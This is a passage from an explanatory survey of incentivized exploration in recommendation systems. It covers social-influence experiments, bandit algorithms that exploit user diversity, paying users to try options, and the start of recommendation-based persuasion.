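The experimenters recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by little-known bands. Participants could play any song, rate it from one to five stars, and then download it for free. About 20% saw only the names of the bands and songs. The experimenters randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each. These participants could also see how many earlier people in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads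 in every world.

The team ran the experiment twice. In the first run, 7,149 people saw the songs in a grid, in a random order for each person. In the second, with 7,192 people, each world listed its songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, while the group without download counts still saw them in random order.

In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without download counts. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of that group. Since the worlds had the same songs and similar participants, no one could have predicted which songs would succeed by knowing more about either. Both effects were larger in the second run, but its audience was also different (74% female, compared with 36% in the first), so the ranked list may not explain the whole increase.

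Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by a song's share of downloads in the group that couldn't see what others had chosen. This measure reflects participants' average taste, so a song that a minority loved would still count as mediocre.

These results need not apply to every market with visible popularity. In a later experiment, reported in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues found that unpredictability is not inherent to social influence. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews also play a part.

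Participants listened to fewer than four of the 48 songs on average, and the median was one. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalyzed the data, separating the decision to play a song from the decision to download it, and found that social influence affected only the decision to play. A song may therefore have few downloads because few people played it, even if those who did liked it as much as a hit.

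## When do differences among users do the exploring?

In the two-option example, the odd new restaurant can stay untried because every diner makes the same calculation. Now suppose one diner in 20 loves odd food and gets 0.5 more from the new restaurant than the others do. Such a diner expects 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 from it, so she goes there unless the bistro has turned out to be worth more than 0.9.

The chance that the new restaurant stays untried falls from 60% to about 10%. In the remaining cases, an enthusiast usually arrives within the first few dozen users, and everyone learns how good the restaurant is. The expected long-run loss drops from 0.072 per user to about 0.003. The enthusiast gives up nothing by going, because she expects to enjoy it more than the bistro.

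This only works if other diners can use what she finds out. Here they can, because they know that her taste adds exactly 0.5. In practice, this depends largely on whether people report what an option is like or just how much they enjoyed it.

### Options with several attributes

Chen and colleagues assume that people report what an option is like. Each visit to one of the N options reveals its attributes with some random noise. Users see estimates of these attributes based on earlier visits, apply their own private weights, and pick the option with the highest weighted total. The platform knows how these weights are distributed in the population, but not the weights of the current user.

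Suppose a bistro scores 0.6 for food and 0.9 for quiet, while a noodle bar scores 0.8 for food and 0.1 for quiet. A food lover with weights of 0.9 on food and 0.1 on quiet values the bistro at 0.63 and the noodle bar at 0.73. Someone who weights them equally values the bistro at 0.75 and the noodle bar at 0.45. Both restaurants therefore keep getting visitors, and people who hate noise can learn from the food lovers' visits how loud the noodle bar is.

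Unlucky early visits can still stop users from trying an option. If they put the estimate for the noodle bar's food at 0.5, the noodle bar looks worse than the bistro on both attributes, so nobody goes there and the estimate never gets corrected.

Chen and colleagues therefore let the platform offer payments. Their algorithm pays users to choose an option only if few people have chosen it so far and the next user would be unlikely to choose it without a payment. A small payment attracts the people who were already closest to choosing the option. In the example, a payment just over 0.1 would attract a diner who cares only about food, while the food lover above would need 0.17 and the diner who weights both equally would need 0.45.

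Payments can stop because of a further assumption, that each option is the true favorite of at least a fraction p of users. Once the estimates are good enough, those users come without being paid. Ignoring constant factors, expected total payments over T users are at most

N² × e^(2/p),

and expected regret is at most

N × e^(2/p) + N × (log T)³.

The limit on payments doesn't depend on T. If preferences are discrete, with separate user types instead of a continuous range of weights, the limit on regret doesn't depend on T either.

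In the standard bandit problem, by contrast, regret has to grow with log T. An algorithm must occasionally return to an option that looks worse, in case the early results were unlucky, and each return adds regret. When users differ, those who prefer that option provide the same data without adding regret.

Discrete preferences matter because they leave a clear gap between each type's favorite and its second choice. Suppose the smallest gap is 0.1. Once every estimated value is within 0.05 of the truth, everyone chooses correctly. Every option gets a steady share of visits, so the chance of an error larger than 0.05 shrinks exponentially over time, and the expected losses add up to a finite total.

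When preferences vary continuously, some users are always almost indifferent, and even a tiny error can mislead them. After t users, a typical error is about 1/√t. An error of that size misleads a share of users of about 1/√t, and each of them loses at most about 1/√t, so the expected loss per user is about 1/t. The total over T users is about log T. Chen and colleagues' bound for this case is slightly looser than this rough calculation.

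The e^(2/p) term is a more serious weakness. If every user has a single favorite, p can't be more than 1/N, so p must be small when there are many options.

| Smallest share of users who prefer any one option (p) | Most options possible | e^(2/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 485 million |
| 0.05 | 20 | 235 quadrillion |

A bound of 485 million is no use to a site with a million users if each user can lose at most 1, though the actual loss could be far smaller. Chen and colleagues also show that polynomials in N and 1/p can replace the exponential term if preferences are discrete or the platform knows p. If the platform knows p and its estimates imply that less than a fraction p of users would choose an option, it can tell that at least one estimate is wrong.

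### When users report only how much they liked it

In Chen and colleagues' model, diners who love noise and diners who hate it report the same noise level for a restaurant. A star rating, by contrast, mixes the restaurant's qualities with the diner's tastes.

*Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems* (Schmit and Riquelme, 2018) studies the selection effect on such ratings when users choose among several options. As in Acemoglu and colleagues' model of reviews, the model adds quality and taste together, and users know part of their taste (their private preference) in advance. The platform shows a score for each option, and the user picks the one whose score plus private preference is highest.

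Suppose hotel A has a quality of 0.7 and hotel B 0.5. Each hotel independently has a 20% chance of suiting a traveler's plans, perhaps because it is near her meeting, which adds 1 to her rating. If the site showed the true qualities, only travelers whom B suited and A didn't would choose B, and their ratings would average 1.5. Everyone else would choose A and rate it 0.94 on average.

A site that publishes average ratings would therefore show B ahead of A. Travelers with no private reason to prefer either hotel would switch to B, which would lower B's average and raise A's. In the long run, both averages settle at about 0.99. About 19% of all travelers then choose B when they would have been 0.2 better off at A, and this continues no matter how many ratings arrive.

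Schmit and Riquelme prove that regret is linear for any scores that converge to average ratings, as long as the best option's lead isn't too large. If each of 100 options specially appeals to 2% of users, and special appeal is worth 1, the lead can be as large as 0.86. The result also covers standard algorithms that explore, since exploring more doesn't remove the bias from the ratings.

One remedy they suggest is to ask users, "How does this item compare to your expectation?" Suppose the site gives hotel B a score of 0.9. A guest whose plans it suits expects 1.9 and gets 1.5, while a guest whose plans it doesn't suit expects 0.9 and gets 0.5. Both report a shortfall of 0.4, and subtracting this from the score gives the true quality of 0.5. It is not known whether real guests could answer this accurately, and the method doesn't work for clicks or other feedback that users give without being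 asked.

Schmit and Riquelme prove that if feedback is unbiased, regret grows only with log T, without payments or deliberate exploration. This requires preferences to vary enough that some users will choose each option whatever its score. Qualities lie between 0 and 1, so a user will choose an option whatever its score if her private preference adds more than 1 for that option and nothing for the others.

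Such users can be rare when there are many options. Suppose each option independently has a 10% chance of adding more than 1 and a 50% chance of adding nothing. With two options, 5% of users are sure to choose a given one. With ten options, only about one in 5,000 are. Other users may choose it too, but the guarantee relies on this small group, so it gets much weaker as the number of options grows.

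### When the system picks for each user

A news site or a clinic often knows something about its users and chooses an option for them. Theorists call this problem a *contextual bandit*, where the context is a description of the user, the options or both. A *greedy* algorithm always picks the option with the highest estimated value for the current user, much as a myopic user would.

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, give clinical trials as a reason to avoid deliberate exploration, since it may be unethical to give a patient a treatment that looks worse. In their model, a patient's expected response to a drug is a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics, and each drug has its own unknown weights.

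They prove that, with two options, greedy regret grows only with log T under two conditions. The first is called *covariate diversity*. Any set of estimates divides patients into those who get drug A and those who get drug B, and both groups must be large and varied enough to show the effect of every characteristic, however wrong the estimates are. The second condition is that the two drugs are almost equally good for not too many patients.

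Covariate diversity is a stronger condition than it looks. Suppose drug B has a quality that benefits every patient equally. If early results badly understate this benefit, the algorithm may give B to nobody. Covariate diversity excludes this case, so the theorem doesn't help with a restaurant that everyone wrongly believes is bad.

Without covariate diversity, or with more than two options, greedy choice works in some runs but may fail in others. Bastani and colleagues therefore propose *Greedy-First*, which starts greedily and keeps testing whether the data on each option are varied enough for the estimates to improve at the best possible rate. If the data aren't varied enough, it switches to a standard algorithm that explores.

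Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti and others in which the greedy algorithm beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets, from areas such as medicine, language and sensors. This is good evidence that varied data can often replace deliberate exploration, but weaker evidence about restaurant sites, where users pick for themselves and know things about their tastes that aren't in the site's data.

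In *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm*, Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) let an adversary choose the contexts and then add a little random noise to each one. If a single set of weights applies to every option, the greedy algorithm's regret grows roughly as √T, even with no initial data. The guarantee weakens with less variety, and halving the standard deviation of the noise makes the regret bound about four times as large.

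If each option has its own weights, the algorithm also needs a few initial observations of every option. The number needed doesn't depend on T, but without these observations regret can grow linearly with T. So variety among users can improve the estimates for a restaurant that already has some reviews, but someone may still have to arrange the first visits.

These results also depend on values being weighted sums. Slivkins and colleagues assumed only that similar contexts and options have similar values, and found that greedy choice fails in almost all cases.

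A platform can try to create variety that its users lack. *Incentivising Exploration and Recommendations for Contextual Bandits with Payments* (Agrawal and Tulabandhula, 2020) does this with random discounts and surcharges. For example, the site might randomly treat the next diner as if she cared more about quiet, by discounting every restaurant in proportion to how quiet it seems. After an initial period in which the platform makes users try every option, regret is sublinear whatever users arrive. But the bound on total payments grows roughly with the square root of the number of users, so it is about ten times as high for 100 times as many users. In the paper's simulations, greedy choice without payments worked well on real data, though the payment method had lower regret on some artificial data.

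Variety can also come from the language model itself, which can give different answers to the same prompt. The usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model preserves some of that randomness. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proves that, if the penalty is strong enough, the model can learn from comparisons without added exploration, with regret that grows very slowly. As the penalty weakens, the answers become less varied and deliberate exploration becomes more useful.

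### Options with no natural audience

In *Online Learning with Diverse User Preferences*, Gan, Yang and colleagues (2019) study a system that sees each user's weights, picks an option, and then observes all of that option's attributes. Its algorithm adds a bonus to options with little data. If every option is best for some users, regret stays below a constant. Each option that is best for nobody adds a term to the regret that grows with log T.

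They also prove that no algorithm that performs reasonably well across all such problems can avoid this growth. An option that looks like nobody's favorite might be the best choice for one group and have had unlucky results so far. Ruling this out takes more trials as the number of users grows, and giving each group its apparent favorite doesn't supply those trials. The number of extra trials is still modest, since log T only doubles as the number of users, T, grows from a thousand to a million.

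The problem is worse when users choose for themselves, because nobody has a reason to run those trials. A restaurant with wrong estimates can look exactly like one that really is nobody's favorite. Chen and colleagues' payments can correct such a mistake, but their guarantee assumes that the restaurant is some users' favorite.

Some attributes are also visible only to unusual users. In the models of Chen and colleagues and Gan and colleagues, every visitor reveals every attribute. But most diners may not notice that the only accessible entrance is locked in the evening. If one visitor in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, a site would need about 20,000 visits to collect 20 reports from wheelchair users, so asking the restaurant would be much faster. The site may need more visits than that, because people who need step-free access have good reason to avoid a restaurant they know nothing about.

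### When other people's data make things worse

Too much diversity can make users worse off, because other people's experiences are less useful to someone who doesn't share their tastes. *Diversity and Exploration in Social Learning* (2019) finds that societies with intermediate levels of diversity have higher average utility than those at either extreme. Between two intermediate levels, the lower one does better over a small number of rounds, when there is little time to benefit from exploration. A sufficiently higher level can do better over a middling number of rounds, but the lower one does better again in the long run.

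One group's data can even harm another group when both want the same thing. In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) imagine a city with two bridges and a navigation system that has not yet learned which is faster. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Of the remaining drivers, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge, and 5% can reach either.

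The system uses LinUCB, a standard algorithm that favors options it has less data on. When it serves all drivers, it quickly collects a lot of data on the top bridge, so it tends to route drivers who have a choice to the bottom bridge. If it served only the minority, most of its data would come from the bottom bridge, and it would tend to route drivers who have a choice to the top one.

If the top bridge is faster, the majority's data harm the minority, whose regret grows at least in proportion to √T when everyone uses the system but stays below a constant when only the minority does. If the bottom bridge is faster, the majority helps the minority by just as much. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always come close to the better of the two results, because the bridges are too similar to tell apart in time.

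The harm in this example is small in absolute terms. The bridges differ in value by 1/√T, which is 0.001 for a million drivers. Only about 2,500 of those drivers have a choice, so even if all of them took the slower bridge, they would lose 2.5 in total. The example shows that extra data can make an exploring system worse for a minority, but it doesn't show that the effect is large in practice.

Raghavan and colleagues also show that the problem nearly disappears when a single set of weights applies to every option and random variation makes the contexts diverse enough. Under these conditions, a greedy algorithm that updates its estimates in batches does almost as well for the minority as any algorithm could, with or without the majority's data. Its total regret grows no faster than roughly T^(1/3), which is 100 for a million users, compared with 1,000 for √T. This works because diverse data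 on one kind of user or option also provide information about the others, whereas in the two-bridge city a trip over one bridge provides no information about the other.

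## Can paying people to try an option work?

Variety among users doesn't help with an option that nobody wants to try. In the two-option example, suppose the bistro has turned out to be worth 0.7. The odd new restaurant has an expected value of 0.4, so the second user will prefer it if she is paid slightly more than 0.3. After her visit, everyone knows both values and the payments can stop.

The bistro is worth more than 0.4 with probability 0.6, and the payment then averages 0.3. Otherwise the second user tries the new restaurant without being paid. The expected one-time payment is therefore 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Without the payment, each user from the third onwards loses 0.072 on average, so the payment is worthwhile once three more users have arrived.

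The better the bistro is, the harder a payment is to justify. If the bistro is worth 0.95, the site has to pay 0.55, and each later user gains only 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 on average. It takes 28 later users for these gains to cover the payment.

It would be cheaper to pay the first user. Before anyone has visited either restaurant, the bistro's expected value is only 0.5, so a payment of 0.1 is enough. If the new restaurant is worth 1, no other option can be better, and if it is worth 0, everyone goes to the bistro, so the site only has to pay once. When results are noisy, the site has to pay repeatedly, and the total could grow large.

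### How much reward a budget can buy

*Incentives encourage greater exploration, research finds* (Steele, 2015) gives birdwatching as an example of the problem. The Cornell Lab of Ornithology relies on volunteers to track where species live, but some volunteers may go only where they expect many sightings, so other areas get little coverage.

In *Incentivizing exploration*, Frazier, Kempe and colleagues (2014) worked out what a principal can achieve by paying users to try options. In their model, everyone sees all past results, and each user picks the option with the highest expected value plus payment. The principal wants a high total reward, but counts a reward t rounds from now at γ^t of its value, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten rounds away counts for about a third as much as one now.

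The discount factor determines whether exploring is worthwhile. When the bistro is worth 0.7, a visit to the new restaurant yields 0.3 less on average, and each later user gains 0.12 from it. With γ = 0.9, the later gains add up to 0.12 × 9 = 1.08, so the visit is worth paying for. With γ = 0.5, they add up to only 0.12, so an impatient principal should leave the new restaurant untried.

Frazier and colleagues compare the results with an ideal plan, in which the principal chooses for everyone. Let b be the principal's total payments and ρ (rho) the total reward, both discounted and both as shares of the ideal plan's reward. The principal can achieve ρ with a budget of b in every problem if

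√b + √(1 − ρ) > √γ.

If the left side is smaller than the right, some problems make it impossible. For γ = 0.9, the formula gives these limits:

| Payments, as a share of the ideal reward | Guaranteed share of the ideal reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 40% | 90% |
| 90% | 100% |

For the hardest problems, the first 10% of spending raises the guarantee by 50 percentage points, while the last 10 points cost as much as half of the ideal reward. In the bistro example, the ideal plan is worth 6.7 when γ = 0.9 and needs only the single payment of 0.1, or 1.5% of that reward.

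The 10% in the top row comes from comparing two totals. Let m be the expected value of the option that looks best at the start. Users left to themselves get at least m per round on average, because they can stay with that option and switch only when another looks better. Their discounted total is therefore at least m / (1 − γ), or 10m. Frazier and colleagues proved a bound that implies the ideal plan is worth at most m / (1 − γ)², or 100m.

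To reach the guarantees, the principal uses a *time-expanded policy*. In each round, it tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to let the user choose freely or pay her to choose the option that a far-sighted plan calls for. The policy is called "time-expanded" because the plan moves forward only in the paid rounds, so it takes longer to carry out.

To see why this works, suppose a fair coin decides whether the principal pays the user in a given round. The best-looking option is currently worth m on average, and the plan calls for an option worth v. In an unpaid round, the reward is m. In a paid round, the reward is v and the payment is m − v, which leaves 2v − m. The average of m and 2v − m is v, the same as if the principal could send the user to the planned option for free. However, discoveries come later and so count for less. With γ = 0.9, the reward minus the payments is still at least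 55% of the ideal reward.

### Users who value money differently

Frazier and colleagues assume that a payment of 0.3 makes up for a loss of 0.3 for everyone. But a professional photographer may refuse to accept a worse camera for a discount that would satisfy an amateur. *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* therefore gives each user a personal conversion rate r, so that a payment of c is worth r × c to her. To offset a loss of 0.3, the platform has to pay 0.3 to someone with r = 1 and 0.6 to someone with r = 0.5, while no payment will persuade someone with r = 0.

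Suppose half of the diners have r = 1 and half have r = 0.5, and the site can't tell them apart. An offer just above 0.6 persuades any diner. An offer just above 0.3 persuades only half of them, so the site waits for one extra diner on average, which costs another 0.12. The lower offer is still cheaper, at about 0.42 in total rather than 0.6.

Platforms often know something about a user's r from past searches and purchases. The paper shows how to use this information to adjust both the coin and the payment. The reward minus payments is then at least 1 − p\*γ times the ideal reward, where p\* depends on how conversion rates vary and how much the platform knows about them. If everyone has r = 1, p\* is 1/2, which gives the 55% above. Better information never lowers the guarantee, and no policy can guarantee a larger share in every problem.

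Paying people to try an option requires the platform to see which option they chose. A funding agency may see only a scientist's result, without knowing whether it came from an ambitious plan or from luck. The paper proves that payments based on results alone can't get people to make the best choices.

### How payments grow when results are noisy

*Multi-armed Bandits with Compensation* (Wang and Huang, 2018) uses a model without priors or discounting. Each user picks the option with the highest sum of average past result and any payment offered.

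Payments and regret can come from different choices. Suppose one restaurant is worth 0.9 on average and another 0.1, but unlucky early results reverse the observed averages. A diner who picks the worse restaurant adds 0.8 of regret, but the site pays nothing because she wanted to go there anyway. The site has to pay her 0.8 to try the better restaurant, which adds no regret.

Wang and Huang prove that any method that keeps regret low in every problem must, in some problems, make payments that grow at least in proportion to log T, where T is the number of users. The method has to keep returning to the worse options, and in these problems the best option usually has a clearly higher average by then, so each return requires a substantial payment. Chen and colleagues' payments don't grow this way because every option in their model has its own enthusiasts.

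Several standard algorithms match this growth rate. One is *UCB*, short for upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus of

√(2 log t / n)

to the average of an option that users have tried n times by round t, then picks the option with the highest total. The payment can never exceed the chosen option's bonus, because its average plus bonus must be at least as high as the leader's average. By the millionth user, the bonus is about 0.53 for an option with 100 visits and 0.05 for one with 10,000.

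Wang and Huang's bound limits total payments to about 2,200 for a million users choosing between two options that differ by 0.1. If all those users chose the worse option, they would lose 100,000 in total.

### Learning what to offer on Airbnb

These models assume that the platform knows how large a payment to offer, or at least how users' responses vary. Hirnschall, Singla and colleagues (2017), in *Learning User Preferences to Incentivize Exploration in the Sharing Economy*, tested whether a platform could learn this. They chose Airbnb apartments because guests tend to avoid places with few reviews, so those places don't get more reviews. In many cities, 20% of the apartments have more than 80% of the reviews.

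The researchers selected 20 New York apartments, half in Manhattan and half in Brooklyn. Within each borough, five had at least 20 reviews and five had at most two. They recruited people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed each participant two randomly chosen apartments with their prices, locations, pictures and ratings. Participants chose one, then either stated the nightly discount that would make them take the other or said that no discount would.

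Of the 943 responses, 758 (80.4%) named a discount, and the average was $27.90 a night. When one apartment had many reviews and the other had few, 83.9% of participants preferred the one with many.

| Preferred apartment | Alternative | Responses | Would switch | Average discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many reviews | Few reviews | 416 | 77.6% | $29.50 |
| Few reviews | Few reviews | 228 | 83.3% | $28.10 |
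| Many reviews | Many reviews | 219 | 82.2% | $25.40 |
| Few reviews | Many reviews | 80 | 81.3% | $25.90 |

People wanted a discount only about $4 larger to move to an apartment with few reviews than to move between two with many, so most of the discount was for giving up the apartment they liked better. Some people would also have moved for less than the average discount. Among those willing to leave an apartment with many reviews for one with few, more than 10% would have done so for $10 or less.

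The researchers then simulated a platform that had to learn these amounts, using the 323 responses from people who would make that switch. An earlier version of the study, *Coordinated Online Learning* (2016), explains that the platform makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and sees only whether the user accepts. It lowers its next offer for that pair of apartments after an acceptance and raises it after a refusal. A refusal moves the offer twice as far as an acceptance, so offers tend towards a level that about two-thirds of people would accept. The changes get smaller as responses accumulate.

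Learning each pair separately is slow. There are 100 ways to switch from one of the ten apartments with many reviews to one of the ten with few, so the platform gets only about three responses for each. Hirnschall and colleagues therefore linked the pairs by assuming that a direct switch never costs more than an indirect one. If people need $10 to switch from apartment A to B and $15 to switch from B to C, they should need at most $25 to switch from A to C. The algorithm regularly adjusts its offers to satisfy this rule, making the largest changes to the offers based on the least data. People can still need a different amount to switch from B to A than from A to B.

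Each new review was assumed to be worth $40 to the platform, based on Airbnb's past referral discounts. An accepted offer of $25 therefore gained the platform $15, and a refused offer gained nothing. Linking the pairs raised the total gain by almost 50% compared with learning each pair separately, mainly because the platform learned much faster from the first 50 responses.

This is good evidence that a platform can learn what to offer from few responses, but weaker evidence that the offers would be worth the money. Nobody booked an apartment or received a discount, and people may accept less, or demand more, when they are spending their own money. The simulation also left out the 22% of people who wouldn't switch from an apartment with many reviews at any price. And the discounts were per night, so on a longer stay the total could easily exceed $40 for a single review.

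### When payment inflates the rating

A guest who got $30 off may write a kinder review. *Incentivized Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandits under Reward Drift* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) cites industry studies in which customers gave higher ratings after receiving discounts or coupons. If payments raise a poor option's average rating above the best option's, users may keep choosing the poor one after the payments stop.

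In their model, a user who receives a payment of x reports

her true reward + f(x).

The function f(x) is called the *reward drift*. The platform sees only the sum and doesn't know f, but f must be zero when there is no payment, never fall as the payment rises, and increase by at most a constant l times the increase in payment. If l is 0.5, for example, raising a payment by 0.2 can raise the rating by at most 0.1.

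The platform runs an ordinary bandit algorithm on the inflated ratings. When the algorithm selects an option that isn't the current leader, the platform pays the user the difference between the two options' average ratings. Liu and colleagues prove that regret and total payments both grow only in proportion to log T when the algorithm is UCB, ε-greedy or Thompson sampling. The ε-greedy algorithm tries a random option with a probability that shrinks over time. Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each option from the data so far and picks the option with the highest value.

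The distortion stays under control because, with UCB, a payment can't exceed the bonus, which shrinks as people try the option. The average inflation of an option's rating after n tries is therefore at most 2l times its current bonus. With l = 0.5 and a million users, that limit is 0.53 after 100 tries and 0.05 after 10,000. If inflated ratings push a poor option into the lead, people then choose it without payment, so their ratings are not inflated and its average falls.

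Liu and colleagues simulated nine options with average rewards from 0.1 to 0.9 over 20,000 rounds. Without exploration, regret was nearly 6,000. The table compares honest ratings with strongly inflated ones, where each unit of payment added 1.1 to the rating:

| Algorithm | Regret, honest ratings | Regret, inflated ratings | Payments, honest ratings | Payments, inflated ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
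| UCB | 349 | 854 | 277 | 423 |
| ε-greedy | 160 | 317 | 186 | 115 |
| Thompson sampling | 25 | 75 | 19 | 25 |

Inflated ratings made regret two to three times as high, but even the worst result was far better than not exploring. Payments under ε-greedy fell, perhaps because people need a smaller payment to try an option once its rating is inflated.

The three conditions on f exclude some realistic reactions. If any gift, however small, adds half a star, the rating jumps as soon as the payment exceeds zero, which breaks the third condition. Smaller payments would then not reduce the inflation. The model also assumes that customers who pay full price rate honestly, but someone who used to get a discount might resent losing it.

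Liu and colleagues' algorithms have to try every option, which is impossible if the options vary continuously. Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits*, extended the approach to this case, still with inflated ratings. They assume that similar options have similar values, so the platform can test a grid of representative options and ignore the rest. If the options vary along d dimensions, regret and total payments both grow roughly as

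T^((d+1)/(d+2)).

For a million users, ignoring constants, this is 10,000 with one dimension and about 63,000 with three. Both are much larger than log T, which is about 14, but the growth is still sublinear. No algorithm's regret can grow more slowly in the worst case, even if the algorithm doesn't need to pay anyone.

The spacing of the grid matters a lot. In a one-dimensional simulation with 20,000 rounds, a grid of 17 options gave a regret of 223 and payments of 45. With only three options, payments were similar but regret was 2,774, because the grid missed the best options. With 100,000 options, the platform couldn't try each one even once, and regret rose to 6,663 and payments to 3,822. It is an open question whether a grid that gets finer around promising options could lower regret in easier problems while keeping payments sublinear.

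### When popularity feeds on itself

In the models so far, a small payment can change any choice, because users always pick the option with the highest total of value and payment. Real users are less predictable, and they often prefer what is already popular. *Incentivized Bandit Learning with Self-Reinforcing User Preferences* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies a platform whose users are more likely to choose options that have satisfied many people before. Such a platform may be able to stop paying once the best option is popular enough.

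In the model, each visit is either good or bad. The chance that the next user chooses an option is proportional to F(S), where S is the option's number of good visits so far plus a starting advantage. A simple case is F(S) = S^α, where α (alpha) measures how strongly an option's past success attracts new users. Suppose there are two restaurants, one with an S of 100 and the other with an S of 10. The next diner has a 76% chance of choosing the first if α is 0.5, 91% if α is 1 and 99% if α is 2.

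A payment makes its target more attractive by an amount G. If users would otherwise choose an option with probability λ (lambda), the payment raises this to

(λ + G) / (1 + G).

With G = 1.5, even an option that almost nobody would choose without payment gets 60% of users. Zhou and colleagues require G to be above 1, so the paid option always gets more than half.

Their policy has three phases:

1. *Explore.* The platform pays users to choose whichever option has the fewest good visits, until every option has had enough for a reliable comparison. The required number grows with log T. If good visits make up 50% of the total at one restaurant and 30% at the other, each needs about 207 good visits when T is a million.
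2. *Build dominance.* The platform pays users to choose the option with the best average until it accounts for at least half of all good visits.
3. *Stop paying.* Users choose for themselves, and popularity does the rest.

Paying can stop for good only if popularity is strong enough. The exact condition is that the infinite sum

1/F(1) + 1/F(2) + 1/F(3) + …

is finite. For F(S) = S^α, this means that α must be greater than 1. With α = 2, the sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65. With α = 1, it is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.

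The proof gives each option its own clock. The average wait for an option's next good visit is proportional to 1/F(S), so the waits get shorter as S grows. If the waits add up to a finite total, an option can receive infinitely many good visits in a finite time. When the first option reaches this point, the others have received only finitely many, so users eventually choose only that option. If α is 1 or less, no option takes over in this way, and the worse options keep a share of users indefinitely, so regret grows linearly after the payments stop.

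Popularity alone could just as easily make a bad option the winner, so the first two phases are meant to give the best option a decisive lead. Zhou and colleagues prove that building this lead takes only about log T rounds, and that the best option is then very unlikely to lose it. Regret and total payments both grow in proportion to log T.

In one simulation, the better of two options had a starting advantage of 1 and the worse one 100, with α = 1.5, so the first user had about a 0.1% chance of choosing the better option without a payment. Regret grew linearly without payments. It also grew linearly when the platform paid only during the first phase, because knowing which option is better doesn't make it popular. With all three phases, regret grew logarithmically. When the researchers made payments or popularity too weak to meet their conditions, regret was no longer sublinear.

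Requiring G to be above 1 is a strong assumption, because a fixed payment must then have more influence than all the options' past records combined, even as those records grow. The researchers also tested the policy only on simulated users, so the value of α on a real site is unknown. More fundamentally, the model assumes that one option is best for everyone. In a city with both vegans and meat-lovers, a policy that leads every diner to the same steakhouse has failed, even if it costs little.

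### Cost, gaming and crowding out

Who pays matters as well as the total cost. In the bistro example, the site pays but later diners get the benefit. Three later users gain enough to cover the expected payment of 0.18, but if the site can recover only a tenth of their gain through commissions, it needs 25.

A limited budget may also achieve nothing. Agrawal and Tulabandhula describe a case with two options in which every new user prefers the same one by more than the platform's entire budget. The platform can't change anyone's choice, so it never learns more about the other option. But this is unlikely in a varied population, where some people will usually switch for a small discount.

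Selective information can replace almost all of the money in some cases. *Recommendation Systems and Self Motivated Users* (Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2018) models an innkeeper who recommends restaurants to guests. Each guest also learns from the previous guest where he ate and whether he liked it. By controlling what else guests learn, the innkeeper can steer nearly all of them to the better restaurant on any budget above zero, although a smaller budget requires more guests. But this works only with one familiar restaurant and one new one, and guests must expect the new one to be better from the start, so it wouldn't persuade anyone to be the first to try the odd new restaurant.

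Users can also game the payments. Hirnschall and colleagues warn that people might refuse offers repeatedly to get higher ones later, or browse certain apartments hoping for a discount on similar ones. Their algorithm would reward repeated refusals, since each one raises the next offer. They reply that one person has little influence in a large market, and that the platform can limit how often it makes the same user an offer. These protections would work less well against an organized group, or against a frequent customer who has learned to wait for discounts.

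Paying people may weaken the motives they already have, an effect called *crowding out*. A birdwatcher who used to explore new areas out of curiosity might start going only where someone pays her to. A discount on an apartment might also make people suspect that something is wrong with it. The models rule out both reactions by assuming that a payment never makes an option less attractive.

The best reply is that a platform should pay only for options that people wouldn't otherwise try, so there is less existing motivation to lose. Room discounts are also so common that guests may hardly notice them as an incentive. The Airbnb survey can't settle the matter, because the roughly 20% of participants who refused every discount may have disliked the apartment rather than the offer. When participants explained their decisions, they mostly mentioned things like location and reviews.

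Even if payments work, they may shift the risks of exploring onto poorer users, because a platform that wants to spend as little as possible will look for people to whom a small discount matters a lot. Hirnschall and colleagues point out that some of these risks are serious, such as an untrustworthy new host, and say that platforms would need to screen the options first. Screening doesn't remove the selection effect, because guests who accept discounts may care more about price and less about comfort than other guests.

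## Can information alone persuade people to explore?

A site that can't afford to pay users to explore still has information they want and don't have, the results of every earlier visit. In 2014, Kremer, Mansour and Perry showed that a site can use this advantage to get users to explore if it stops publishing results and gives each user only a recommendation. The site usually recommends the option that looks best, but sometimes recommends one it needs more data on. The user can't tell which kind of recommendation she got, so following it can still be her best choice.

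A recommendation is *incentive-compatible* if a self-interested user does best to follow it, given what she knows. Formally, if the site recommends option a to user t, then for every other option b,

E[value of a − value of b | the site recommends a to user t] ≥ 0,

assuming that earlier users followed their own recommendations. The user knows the prior, her place in the queue and the rule the site uses to choose recommendations. She doesn't know what earlier users found, so the method can fail if she has heard about it from a friend.

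### Two restaurants, three visits

Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026), in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, illustrate this method with the numbers from the two-option example, where the bistro is worth anything from 0 to 1 and the odd new restaurant has a 40% chance of being worth 1. The site announces this rule:

1. User 1 gets a recommendation for the bistro.
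2. User 2 gets one for the new restaurant if the bistro turned out to be worth at most 0.8, and for the bistro otherwise.
3. User 3 gets one for the new restaurant if it proved better than the bistro or if nobody has tried it yet, and for the bistro otherwise.
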